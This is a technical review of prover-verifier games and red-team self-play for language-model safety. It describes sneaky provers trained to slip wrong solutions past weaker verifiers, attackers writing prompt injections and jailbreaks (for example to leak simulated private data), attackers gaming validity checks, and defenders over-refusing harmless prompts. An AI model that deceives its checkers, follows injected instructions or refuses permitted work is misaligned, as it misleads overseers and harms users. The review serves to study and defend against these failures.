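| Correct, accepted | 1 | 1 | −1 | Verifier and helpful prover both gain |
| Correct, rejected | 0 | 0 | −1 | Verifier and helpful prover both lose out |
| Wrong, accepted | 0 | −1 | 1 | None: the sneaky prover gains at the verifier's expense |
| Wrong, rejected | 1 | −1 | 0 | None: the verifier gains at the sneaky prover's expense |

When the helpful prover writes a correct solution, it and the verifier receive the same reward, as in a common-payoff game. When the sneaky prover writes a wrong solution, its reward and the verifier's add up to 1 whatever the verdict, as in a constant-sum game. The game as a whole is partly cooperative, but within each exchange the rewards are either shared or opposed, and the verifier has to infer which from the solution itself.

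Kirchner and colleagues compare the game to consultancy because the provers never answer each other and the verifier sees one argument at a time. The helpful prover earns nothing for pointing out flaws in a sneaky solution, so the verifier has to find them alone.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea, using a single prover that always argues for "yes". The verifier gains by answering correctly, so the two cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". What they learn depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problems, every equilibrium is a reliable method of checking, because the prover can do no better than supply real proofs where they exist. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages. Suppose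 half the answers are "yes" and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". With uninformative messages, the prover's loss is 0.69 on every problem. With messages that reveal the truth, its loss is zero when the answer is "yes" but unlimited when it is "no", so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. If both commit at once, reliable checking is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover, since neither player can start a useful exchange alone.

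Anil and colleagues also compared their game with a fully cooperative one. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, they fixed the verifier's weights and trained the prover further to get a "yes". The verifier still recognised every real example, and the prover almost never fooled it. A verifier trained in the cooperative game, where the prover was always rewarded for helping it be right, also recognised every real example but accepted every false claim. The task is tiny, but the result suggests that a verifier needs to train against an adversarial prover if it will face one later.

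Kirchner and colleagues prove that in a Stackelberg equilibrium of their game, with the verifier committing first, the helpful prover is always right, and the verifier accepts its solutions and rejects any wrong solution that any prover could write. The proof assumes that some available verifier can judge every solution perfectly. A weak model may not be able to do this, even with help, so the theorem describes a goal for training and does not predict the result.

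### Training on school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested the game on grade-school word problems with known answers. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in the main runs had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. One model played both provers, with a different prompt for each role. A round went as follows:

1. The verifier trains on solutions from the original prover and from provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. It learns to score the correct ones higher.
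2. The researchers fix the verifier and train the prover with reinforcement learning, giving it the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's data, return both models to their starting weights and begin the next round.

Training in rounds approximates a game in which the verifier commits first, because the prover adapts to a fixed verifier within each round. A trick that works in one round enters the verifier's training data for the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one.

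The reward that worked best departs from the theory, in which the helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one. The algorithm compares each score with the average for the same problem and role. If a solution scores above average, the prover gains the difference when the solution fits its role and loses it when it doesn't. Any solution with a below-average score gets −1. The helpful prover gets −0.2 for a wrong solution that scores 0.2 above average, but −1 for a correct one that scores slightly below average.

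Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, but the helpful and sneaky provers then developed distinct styles. A verifier can do well in training by recognising which prover wrote a solution, without checking the mathematics, but this does not help it catch a wrong solution written in the helpful style. Under the preferred reward, a very small model could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but could do little better than guess in the last round. Under the reward closer to the theory, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

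OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. Seventy-five contractors judged solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. Some solutions came from a model trained only to get correct answers. This model had learned to solve each problem in several ways, and its text became largely unintelligible later in training even though its answers were still right. The paper reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on less optimised ones.

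The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round, and contractors judged them faster. By the end, contractors judged these solutions about as accurately as those of the model before training. The game therefore prevented the loss of legibility that came with training for correctness, but did not make the solutions more legible than they were before training.

The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. Contractors judged its solutions less accurately in later rounds, which suggests that its errors had become harder for people, as well as the verifier, to spot. But this result came from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it.

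### The accuracy lost

OpenAI reported that the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put their accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax, but acknowledge that they may have overestimated it because the prover had to work out its answer in the same text the verifier graded. Earlier versions of the model trained for correctness were less accurate but more legible, though nobody had a principled rule for stopping training there.

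More recent models show a similar but weaker pattern. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first for usefulness and was among the four most accurate, so a capable model can still write reasoning that weaker ones can use. The study included only reasoning that had led to correct answers, and it did not test whether the reasoning helped the small models notice mistakes.

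The sneaky role may explain part of the gain in legibility. Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, in which the prover earned the verifier's score whether or not its solution was correct. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added its solutions to the verifier's data. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, but contractors did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This comparison comes from the same flawed pilot, so it only weakly suggests that people benefit from a prover whose reward also depends on being right.

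### Verifier size and shared weights

The training worked when the verifier was about 60 to 1,000 times smaller than the prover, measured by computing power. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One problem asked for the age of a man who is five times as old as his daughter, who is three times as old as a three-year-old. The prover repeated phrases about "useful notations", converted the ages into dollars and answered 385 instead of 45.

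Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The provers solved problems well, but people found their solutions hard to judge, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either failure. If their explanation is right, an overseer cannot choose a verifier on trust alone, because the gap between the two models also affects what the prover learns.

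The two roles may also have interfered with each other. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, as the sneaky prover learned to give wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues think this may be because the roles share weights, so an update that makes the model better at wrong answers in one role can affect the other. Kenton and colleagues also used one model for opposed roles, but their solver and critic had different tasks. In the prover–verifier game, both provers solve the same kind of problem, and the sneaky prover is rewarded for mistakes that the helpful prover has to avoid.

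Shared weights also make it harder to tell whether the verifier improved. The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to fool the verifier in later rounds. That could mean the verifier had improved, or that training in the helpful role was hindering the sneaky prover. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers with separate weights. These also took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds, so the verifiers had improved.

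### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn its reasoning into something a person can check. Kim and Lee built a game around this idea in February 2026. They train a solver for correctness, then fix its weights. A translator rewrites each solution in one of two roles. As the faithful translator, it must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. As the sneaky translator, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier again earns reward for telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

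Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium if and only if the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts the translator's versions of correct solutions, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. The theorem no longer requires a prover to solve every problem, so the solver may still be wrong. But like Kirchner and colleagues' proof, it assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

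The solver and translator started from Llama 2 7B and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2 1.5B, both open-weight models. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, accuracy was:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. This is a modest achievement, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Making the translations easier to check matters more, and there is limited evidence that this happened. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and Kim and Lee observed that the faithful translations became shorter and better structured. They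 did not test whether people could judge the translations more accurately.

One of the paper's examples casts some doubt on the improvement. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. Before training, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's shorter translation stopped at 126 and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same steps but gave the answer as 126, so a reader would need the missing addition to see which answer was right.

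The comparison with ordinary prover–verifier training is also uncertain. Kim and Lee reproduced the earlier method with different models, prompts and training algorithms, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training. Their version kept only 27% of the accuracy gained by training for correctness, compared with about half in the original experiment. They also warn that their ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score. Letting it reason first would show how much of the difference comes from separating the two tasks.

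Separating the solver from the translator also changes what the cooperative player is rewarded for. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the helpful prover is never rewarded for a wrong solution. In Kim and Lee's theoretical game, the faithful translator is rewarded for making the solver's answer convincing even when it is wrong. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on those the faithful translator has the same incentive as the sneaky one.

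Their training reward only partly corrects this. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above average loses points equal to its distance above the average in standard deviations, while one that scores below average loses 2 points. The translator therefore does best with a score just above average. It has no incentive to be as persuasive as possible, but it has none to expose the mistake either, and it also loses 2 points if it corrects the answer. An overseer who wanted it to report the solver's errors would need to add a reward for doing so.

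### Where the labels come in

These games need the correct answer to every training problem, whereas debate with opposed rewards can use a judge's votes alone. Kirchner and colleagues use the correct answers to train the verifier and to check whether each prover's solution fits its role. Without those answers, nobody could tell the sneaky prover's successes from the helpful prover's.

If a fallible judge's verdicts replaced the labels, the sneaky prover could still expose the verifier's mistakes but not the judge's. Suppose the judge always mistakes a certain kind of wrong solution for a correct one. The verifier would learn to accept such solutions, and the helpful prover would earn reward for writing them. The sneaky prover would have no reason to write them, because they would count as correct.

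Labels for final answers also do not show which steps of a solution are sound. *SPC* (2025), which trains a critic against a sneaky generator of errors, tests individual steps. It replaces one step of a correct solution and has a model finish the problem several times from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This labels individual steps without human annotation, but measuring success still requires knowing the final answers.

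The hope is that a verifier trained on labelled problems will still recognise errors, and the prover will still write legibly, on questions without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single set of school problems and did not test this. They expect training on a wide range of subjects to help, and suggest that the verifier could alternatively learn from signals such as whether several solutions agree. Relying on agreement would bring back the problem of shared mistakes that affects cooperative debate.

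### Whether the verifier resists other opponents

A verifier that has trained against one sneaky prover may have learned to detect only that prover's attacks. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers under three different rewards, including one that rewarded only a high score. Against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the opening round. Against verifiers a thousandth of its size, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round after the opening one. The training therefore made attacks harder, including kinds the verifier had not seen, but Kirchner and colleagues say their tests are far from complete.

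Errors produced in other ways may expose weaknesses that these attacks missed. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) had five other models diagnose and correct wrong solutions from models trained by three methods. The errors were easiest to correct when the model had trained without an opponent, harder when it had trained by a method modelled on Kirchner and colleagues', and hardest when it had trained in dialogue with a model that diagnosed its errors. This shows that the choice of opponent affects how difficult the training examples are, but not that a verifier trained by one method would fail against another. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) collects mistakes that human experts wrote or revised, partly in the hope that they cover kinds of error that adversarial training misses.

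A verifier can do well on average and still always fail on some problems. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that safety depends on the worst case, while ordinary training reduces the average error. They also show that Anil and colleagues' link between equilibria and reliable checking breaks down when the players can use a wider range of strategies. To address these problems, they propose basing the rewards on the verifier's worst error and letting the verifier question the prover over several turns.

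In an experiment on finding bugs in Python programs, the trained verifier judged each test program ten times. Most games reduced the number of programs it misjudged every time, compared with a verifier trained alone, and this number was lowest when the verifier questioned two provers separately. Average accuracy rose most, by around 11%, in that game and in the version where the verifier questions a single prover. A later change to the training method also greatly raised the accuracy of the verifier trained alone, so the advantage of training with provers is less certain.

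A guarantee against every possible prover has to come from the structure of the check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference schedule that has to meet J requirements. If the organiser checks one requirement at random against fixed records, a schedule that breaks any requirement fails with probability at least 1/J, however persuasively a model defends it. They also ran simulations in which one model defended wrong answers and a verifier model rejected most of them. These results cover only the deceptive strategies tested, whereas the 1/J bound holds for any strategy. For the many questions with no fixed records to check against, an overseer can only test a trained verifier against as many different opponents as possible.

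## Red-team self-play with opposed and with separate rewards

Developers who want a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests face the same difficulty as designers of prover–verifier games, because a model that resists one opponent may still fail against another. Human testers once wrote most red-teaming prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the work by having one model write questions for a chatbot while a classifier flagged the offensive replies. Out of 500,000 questions from an untrained attacker, 3.7% got an offensive reply. Developers can then train the chatbot on its failures and train the attacker by rewarding it when it succeeds.

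An attacker rewarded only for success tends to find something that works and repeat it. After reinforcement learning, more than 40% of Perez and colleagues' questions got an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the same word, even though the attacker was penalized for drifting too far from its original way of writing. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains that this penalty keeps prompts from turning into gibberish but gives the attacker no reason to look for new ones, so it adds rewards for randomness and novelty. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a reward for success by terms for staying close to an assigned example, differing in style from earlier attempts and keeping the prompt short, so an attacker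 can't make up for neglecting one term by doing well on another. Its attacker succeeded 79% of the time and had a diversity score of 0.14, while one trained mainly for success succeeded 96% of the time but scored only 0.02 for diversity.

In all of these experiments the defender's weights stayed fixed. In self-play the defender also learns, so an attack that works now may soon stop working.

### A zero-sum game and its safety theorem

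*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple zero-sum game. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender responds, and a reward model gives the exchange a score r between −1 and 1. The defender's reward is r and the attacker's is −r. An unsafe response scores −1, and any safe response scores 0 or more.

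Their theorem says that in every Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The proof supposes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender would give an unsafe response to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's average score must be −1.
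3. The defender could instead refuse everything, which would score 0.
4. The defender would gain by changing its strategy alone, so this was not an equilibrium.

Step 3 relies on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a refusal scores zero because it is safe but unhelpful. If the reward model penalized unhelpful replies enough to give refusals −1 too, the defender would gain nothing by refusing and the proof would fail.

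The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the defender will be useful. Suppose the attacker sends only requests for which no response scores above 0. A defender that refuses everything then does as well as it can, and the attacker cannot lower its score. These strategies form an equilibrium in which the defender is safe but useless.

Another limitation is that the proof treats the response to each prompt as fixed, while a language model samples its responses. Suppose the defender scores an average of 0 on the attacker's usual prompts. On another prompt, the defender gives a safe answer worth 0.6 in 70% of cases and an unsafe answer worth −1 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.12. The attacker has no reason to switch to this prompt because that would raise the defender's score. The two strategies can therefore still be in equilibrium, even though the defender answers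 this prompt unsafely 30% of the time.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. They offer a stronger theorem based on subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best response to every prompt, whether or not the attacker would send it. If every prompt has at least one response that counts as safe, such as a refusal, every response the defender might give in this equilibrium is safe.

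Wen and colleagues' proof does not use the attacker's reward, so it holds for both opposed and separate rewards. But it assumes that the defender already responds perfectly to every prompt. In practice, training can only improve the defender's responses to prompts it is trained on, and the attacker's reward matters because it determines which prompts those are.

### The rewards used in training

Liu and colleagues train a single model to play both attacker and defender. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless, all drawn from WildJailbreak, and the attacker rewrites half of each kind before they reach the defender. WildGuard, the safety classifier that also supplied rewards in *The Alignment Waltz*, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

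The defender gains reward for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses for doing the reverse. The attacker receives the negative of both amounts, so it can gain by getting the defender to give a harmful response or refuse a harmless prompt. As in *The Alignment Waltz*, someone has to sort the original requests in advance, but nobody has to label individual responses.

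Two further rewards are not part of the game in the theorem. Both players earn reward for separating their private reasoning from their public text. The attacker also earns reward when its rewritten prompt has the same label, harmful or harmless, as the original request. What one player earns from these rewards is not subtracted from the other player's reward, so their total is no longer constant.

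Liu and colleagues argue that these rewards are constraints on what the players may do. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They conclude that the theorem applies unchanged because the payoff is still zero-sum within those constraints. This conclusion seems premature, because the proof uses a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid, and an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt, which they also appear to forbid. A repaired proof could use a defender that refuses only harmful prompts, but it would have to assume that the defender can tell which prompts are harmful.

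Liu and colleagues also added supervised training on 30,000 examples written by the original model, because self-play alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. The theorem doesn't cover this training either. The table shows the results for two models. "Fixed attacks" means the defender trained on a fixed set of prompts, with the same added examples.

| Model and training | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval score |
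|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 86.4% | 27.8% | 99.2% | 33.4 |
| Fixed attacks | 56.6% | 15.9% | 99.2% | 35.6 |
| Self-play | 48.9% | 16.1% | 97.9% | 34.9 |
| Self-play without added examples | 31.8% | 7.6% | 94.0% | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 67.5% | 25.9% | 98.4% | 24.7 |
| Fixed attacks | 25.9% | 13.7% | 94.1% | 22.6 |
| Self-play | 21.4% | 14.4% | 93.6% | 21.4 |
| Self-play without added examples | 14.0% | 10.9% | 85.2% | 17.7 |

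Self-play made both models much safer, but training on fixed attacks produced most of the same improvement. Using an attacker that changed during training helped further on WildJailbreak, the source of the training requests, but not on HarmBench, a separate collection of attacks. With a larger Qwen model, self-play improved safety more than fixed attacks did on both benchmarks.

Self-play had a clearer effect on the attacker. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its prompts, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the prompts from self-play. Training against a defender that keeps learning seems to make the attacker vary its methods, even without an explicit reward for diversity.

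Self-play does not always keep attacks diverse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, and the attacks still became less diverse. Two recent techniques for preserving variety did not fix this. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's self-play at production scale. Its preliminary experiments suggest that facing many different defenders makes the attacker less likely to rely on one strong attack.

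### Separate goals for the attacker and defender

Paulus and colleagues, at Meta, argue that the attacker's and defender's aims are not exact opposites. They want the defender to answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. They want the attacker to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. If the attacker makes the defender write gibberish instead, the defender has failed, but researchers learn little about its safety.

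Their rewards follow from this:

- When the original request is harmless, the defender earns reward for complying and the attacker earns reward for getting a deflection.
- When the original request is harmful, the defender earns reward for deflecting and the attacker earns reward for getting compliance.

The game is constant-sum when a response either complies or deflects, because one player succeeds and the other fails. The exceptions are responses that do neither, like gibberish, or some of both.

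The judge is a language model that picks the better of two responses, because Paulus and colleagues consider such comparisons more reliable than scores. To train the attacker, the judge compares two rewritten prompts by the responses they received. A prompt that changes the meaning of the original request always ranks below one that preserves it.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues instead that zero-sum rewards stabilise self-play and prevent degenerate solutions in which both players' scores rise together. Separate rewards leave some room for such solutions. For example, both players would benefit if the judge saw a response to a harmful request as both a good deflection and real compliance.

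### A harmless prompt that the defender refuses

Suppose an odd but harmless prompt asks for a ransom note from a cat that wants its dinner an hour earlier. The table shows what each player would earn if the defender refused, wrote the note or wrote gibberish. Each cell gives the defender's reward first and the attacker's second.

| Payoff | Refuses | Writes the note | Writes gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
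| Opposed, based only on harm | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Opposed, based on harm and refusal (Liu and colleagues) | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| Opposed, based on compliance | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Separate (Paulus and colleagues) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

To keep the numbers simple, the table sets each of Liu and colleagues' two rewards at 1, omits the rewards for format and faithful rewriting, and replaces Paulus and colleagues' comparisons with scores of 0 or 1. Its scores are also based on the assumption that WildGuard would not mistake gibberish for a refusal.

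Only the payoff that depends solely on harm encourages over-refusal. With that payoff, the defender earns 1 whether it refuses or writes the note, but it cannot be certain that an odd prompt is harmless. Refusing is therefore the better choice whenever answering might produce something harmful.

The other payoffs discourage refusal. Let p be the probability, given what the defender can see, that a prompt is harmful, and suppose that answering a harmful prompt always produces a harmful response. Under Liu and colleagues' rewards, answering earns an expected reward of 2(1 − p) − 2p and refusing earns 2p, so the defender should answer when p is below one third. Under Paulus and colleagues' rewards, answering earns 1 − p and refusing earns p, so it should answer when p is below one half.

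Over-refusal therefore depends on whether the defender loses reward for refusing harmless prompts, not on whether the rewards are opposed. A developer could also change the threshold within the zero-sum game. For example, if the refusal reward were twice the harm reward, the defender should answer whenever p is below 40%. No setting of these rewards helps when the defender cannot distinguish a harmless prompt from prompts that are usually harmful.

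The last two rows give the defender identical rewards and differ only in the attacker's rewards. When the rewards are opposed, the attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a refusal. When they are separate, it gains only from the refusal, so it has a reason to look for harmless prompts that seem dangerous, which the defender needs to practise on to stop over-refusing. Bullwinkel and colleagues also reward their defender for helpful answers to harmless requests, but those requests come straight from a dataset and their attacker works only on harmful ones. Their defender therefore gets no practice on harmless prompts that an attacker has made look suspicious.

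The gibberish argument has less force against Liu and colleagues' actual rewards than against the version in the third row. Their defender earns the full reward for answering the cat prompt with gibberish, because the response is neither harmful nor a refusal. The attacker gains from gibberish only when the request is harmful, because it then loses less reward from a harmless non-refusal than from a refusal. A different weakness of their game is that it does not directly reward a good answer over a useless one.

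### Whether the players should share weights

Paulus and colleagues also object to training one model in both roles. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Shared weights could also mix the two objectives, make the attacks weaker and less varied, or lead the attacker to start refusing its own task. The standard Llama model refused to write attacks, so they used a version without safety training as the attacker and kept the standard model as the defender, which would be impossible with one set of weights.

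Liu and colleagues prefer a single model because it needs less memory. They normalised the rewards for each role separately, which they found was critical when one model learns from opposite signals.

Whether the attacker and defender share weights doesn't determine whether their rewards are zero-sum. Wen and colleagues use separate models because they expect shared weights to cause conflicting updates, but they keep the rewards for harm and refusal zero-sum.

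### How much of the improvement comes from the payoff

Paulus and colleagues compared their method with the model that Liu and colleagues had released. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, including versions of the separate-reward game with one or more parts changed. Arena-Hard measures how well a model handles difficult, open-ended requests.

| Training | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard score |
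|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 55.5 |
| Zero-sum self-play (Liu and colleagues) | 16.8% | 41.1% | 52.2 |
| Separate rewards, full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 56.3 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 60.6 |
| Scores and a different learning algorithm | 14.9% | 22.3% | 51.5 |

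The full method was much safer than zero-sum self-play and more useful on Arena-Hard, though it scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval (27.6 compared with 28.6). Two automated attacks that adapt readable prompts to the defender succeeded against it 7% and 10% of the time, compared with 37% and 40% against the zero-sum model. The zero-sum model did slightly better against a third attack, which produces unreadable strings. Paulus and colleagues had trained their defender only against natural-language attacks.

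The separate payoff probably explains only a small part of these gains, because the defender got most of its improvement even when the attacker learned only the output format and its payoff hardly mattered. Without further attacker training, the rate of successful attacks on HarmBench rose only from 4.7% to 5.1%. The rate on WildJailbreak roughly doubled, so training the attacker did help, but it stayed far below the zero-sum model's rate.

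Other parts of the method mattered more. During training, the full method generates prompts and responses with a moving average of each model's recent weights, which keeps learning stable. Without this averaging, the defender was less safe than the zero-sum model on both tests, even with separate rewards. Judging responses one at a time also removed much of the benefit.

The model in the last row is the closest comparison with Liu and colleagues' method, because it uses scores and a similar learning algorithm. It was safer than the zero-sum model on both sets of attacks but did worse on plain harmful requests, where 8.4% of those in HarmBench succeeded, compared with 3.8% for the zero-sum model. It answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts (93.6% compared with 98.4%), but slightly more of those in XSTest, a set of harmless requests containing alarming words (85.2% compared with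 82.8%). Even this comparison changes both the payoff and the sharing of weights. To isolate the payoff's effect, Paulus and colleagues would need a run that gave the attacker the negative of the defender's reward and left everything else the same, and they do not report one.

Separate rewards did not prevent over-refusal either. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble attacks, compliance fell from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama. When Paulus and colleagues ran the zero-sum method on Llama, compliance was 72.8%. Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for their run, using a different judge, so the rerun may not show the zero-sum method at its best. On XSTest, however, the Llama defender with separate rewards improved from 84.4% to 88.0%.

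In Liu and colleagues' experiments, over-refusal also varied widely under the same game rewards. Their Llama model answered 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts without private reasoning, 85.2% with it, and 93.6% with both private reasoning and the supervised examples.

Paulus and colleagues attribute their Llama result to a weak attacker that rarely wrote harmless prompts convincing enough to make the defender refuse. The defender therefore seldom received the penalty for refusing such prompts and could not learn from it. They suggest adding more of these prompts to the training data, but did not do so in their experiments because they wanted to study the effects of the game itself.

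## OpenAI's GPT-Red and its asymmetric rewards

Paulus and colleagues' attacker was too weak to give their Llama defender much practice. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a far stronger attacker trained by self-play. Its training used about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. According to the paper *GPT-Red*, no larger safety training run is on record. OpenAI then trained its next product, GPT-5.6, on GPT-Red's attacks.

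Most of these attacks were prompt injections, which are pieces of text meant to make a model follow instructions it should not trust, against the wishes of its developer or user. In a direct injection, the user types the text into a chat to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the text is in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. These attacks are more dangerous when the model is an agent that can send messages or run programs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had already described using reinforcement learning to find such attacks on the company's browser agent.

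### What each player earns

A round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker writes text for one designated place in the material that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times and revise them.
3. The attacker submits a final version, and automatic checks decide whether it obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns 0.
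4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. The program calculates both rewards, and the learning algorithm updates both models.

In indirect injection rounds, the attacker earns reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. OpenAI built these rounds from tasks it already used for training, so it could score the defender's work without labelling each attack by hand.

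OpenAI calls the rewards "typically asymmetric" but gives no formula, so the table shows two simple possibilities. In the first, the defender earns 1 point only if it both resists the attack and finishes its task. In the second, it earns half a point for each. Each cell lists the attacker's reward, then the defender's, then the total.

| Outcome | Defender must do both | Half a point for each |
|---|---|---|
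| Resists and finishes the task | 0, 1 (total 1) | 0, 1 (total 1) |
| Resists but does not finish | 0, 0 (total 0) | 0, 0.5 (total 0.5) |
| Attack succeeds, task finished | 1, 0 (total 1) | 1, 0.5 (total 1.5) |
| Attack succeeds, task not finished | 1, 0 (total 1) | 1, 0 (total 1) |

Neither version is constant-sum. In the first, neither player earns anything if the defender resists the attack but abandons its task. In the second, both earn something if the defender writes a good report for the user and also sends private data to a stranger.

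Rewarding the defender for completing its task as well as for resisting attacks discourages it from becoming safe by doing nothing. A defender that stops work whenever it encounters outside text resists every attack, but it earns a reward of 0 if it must also complete the task. Liu and colleagues' penalty for refusing harmless prompts similarly discourages over-refusal.

The attacker is also rewarded for only some of the defender's losses. If it were rewarded for all of them, it could earn reward by deleting figures the defender needed, even if the defender ignored every malicious instruction. This resembles the gibberish problem that led Paulus and colleagues to separate the two players' rewards. OpenAI's rule gives no reward for such sabotage. In some tasks, a further rule forbids it by requiring an attacker that replaces an image to keep the facts the defender needs to answer the user.

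These rewards are asymmetric but not very cooperative. Moving from one outcome in the table to another never makes both players better off, and the attacker gains nothing by helping the defender finish its task.

Other parts of GPT-Red's training were closer to zero-sum. For direct injections, a program checked whether the defender broke a rule, such as one against revealing a PIN, and OpenAI often rewarded the attacker and defender symmetrically. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red to write jailbreaks, which try to get forbidden content from a model. A grader scored how close the response came to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker tried to raise the score while the defender tried to lower it.

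### Validity as part of the reward

An attacker in a simulation can cheat by changing things that no real attacker could reach, so OpenAI limits each attack to one tool's output or a few unprivileged files. Some tasks also restrict the attack's format or length. For jailbreaks, the checks reject conversations that no plausible user would have, and requests that already contain the harmful content and only ask for something like a translation.

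An invalid attack earns 0, the same as a valid attack that fails. An attacker that breaks the rules therefore gives up only its chance of winning fairly, and that chance shrinks as the defenders improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checks miss 5% of invalid attacks and that those always succeed. An invalid attack then earns 0.05 on average. If valid attacks succeed 30% of the time, the attacker earns more by following the rules, but if they succeed only 2% of the time, cheating more than doubles its reward.

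A penalty of k for each invalid attack that the checks catch would reduce the value of cheating to 0.05 − 0.95k, which is less than 0.02 if k is above about 0.03. Without a penalty, the checks have to become more accurate as the defenders become more robust. OpenAI inspected its checks and judged them highly effective, but did not publish an error rate.

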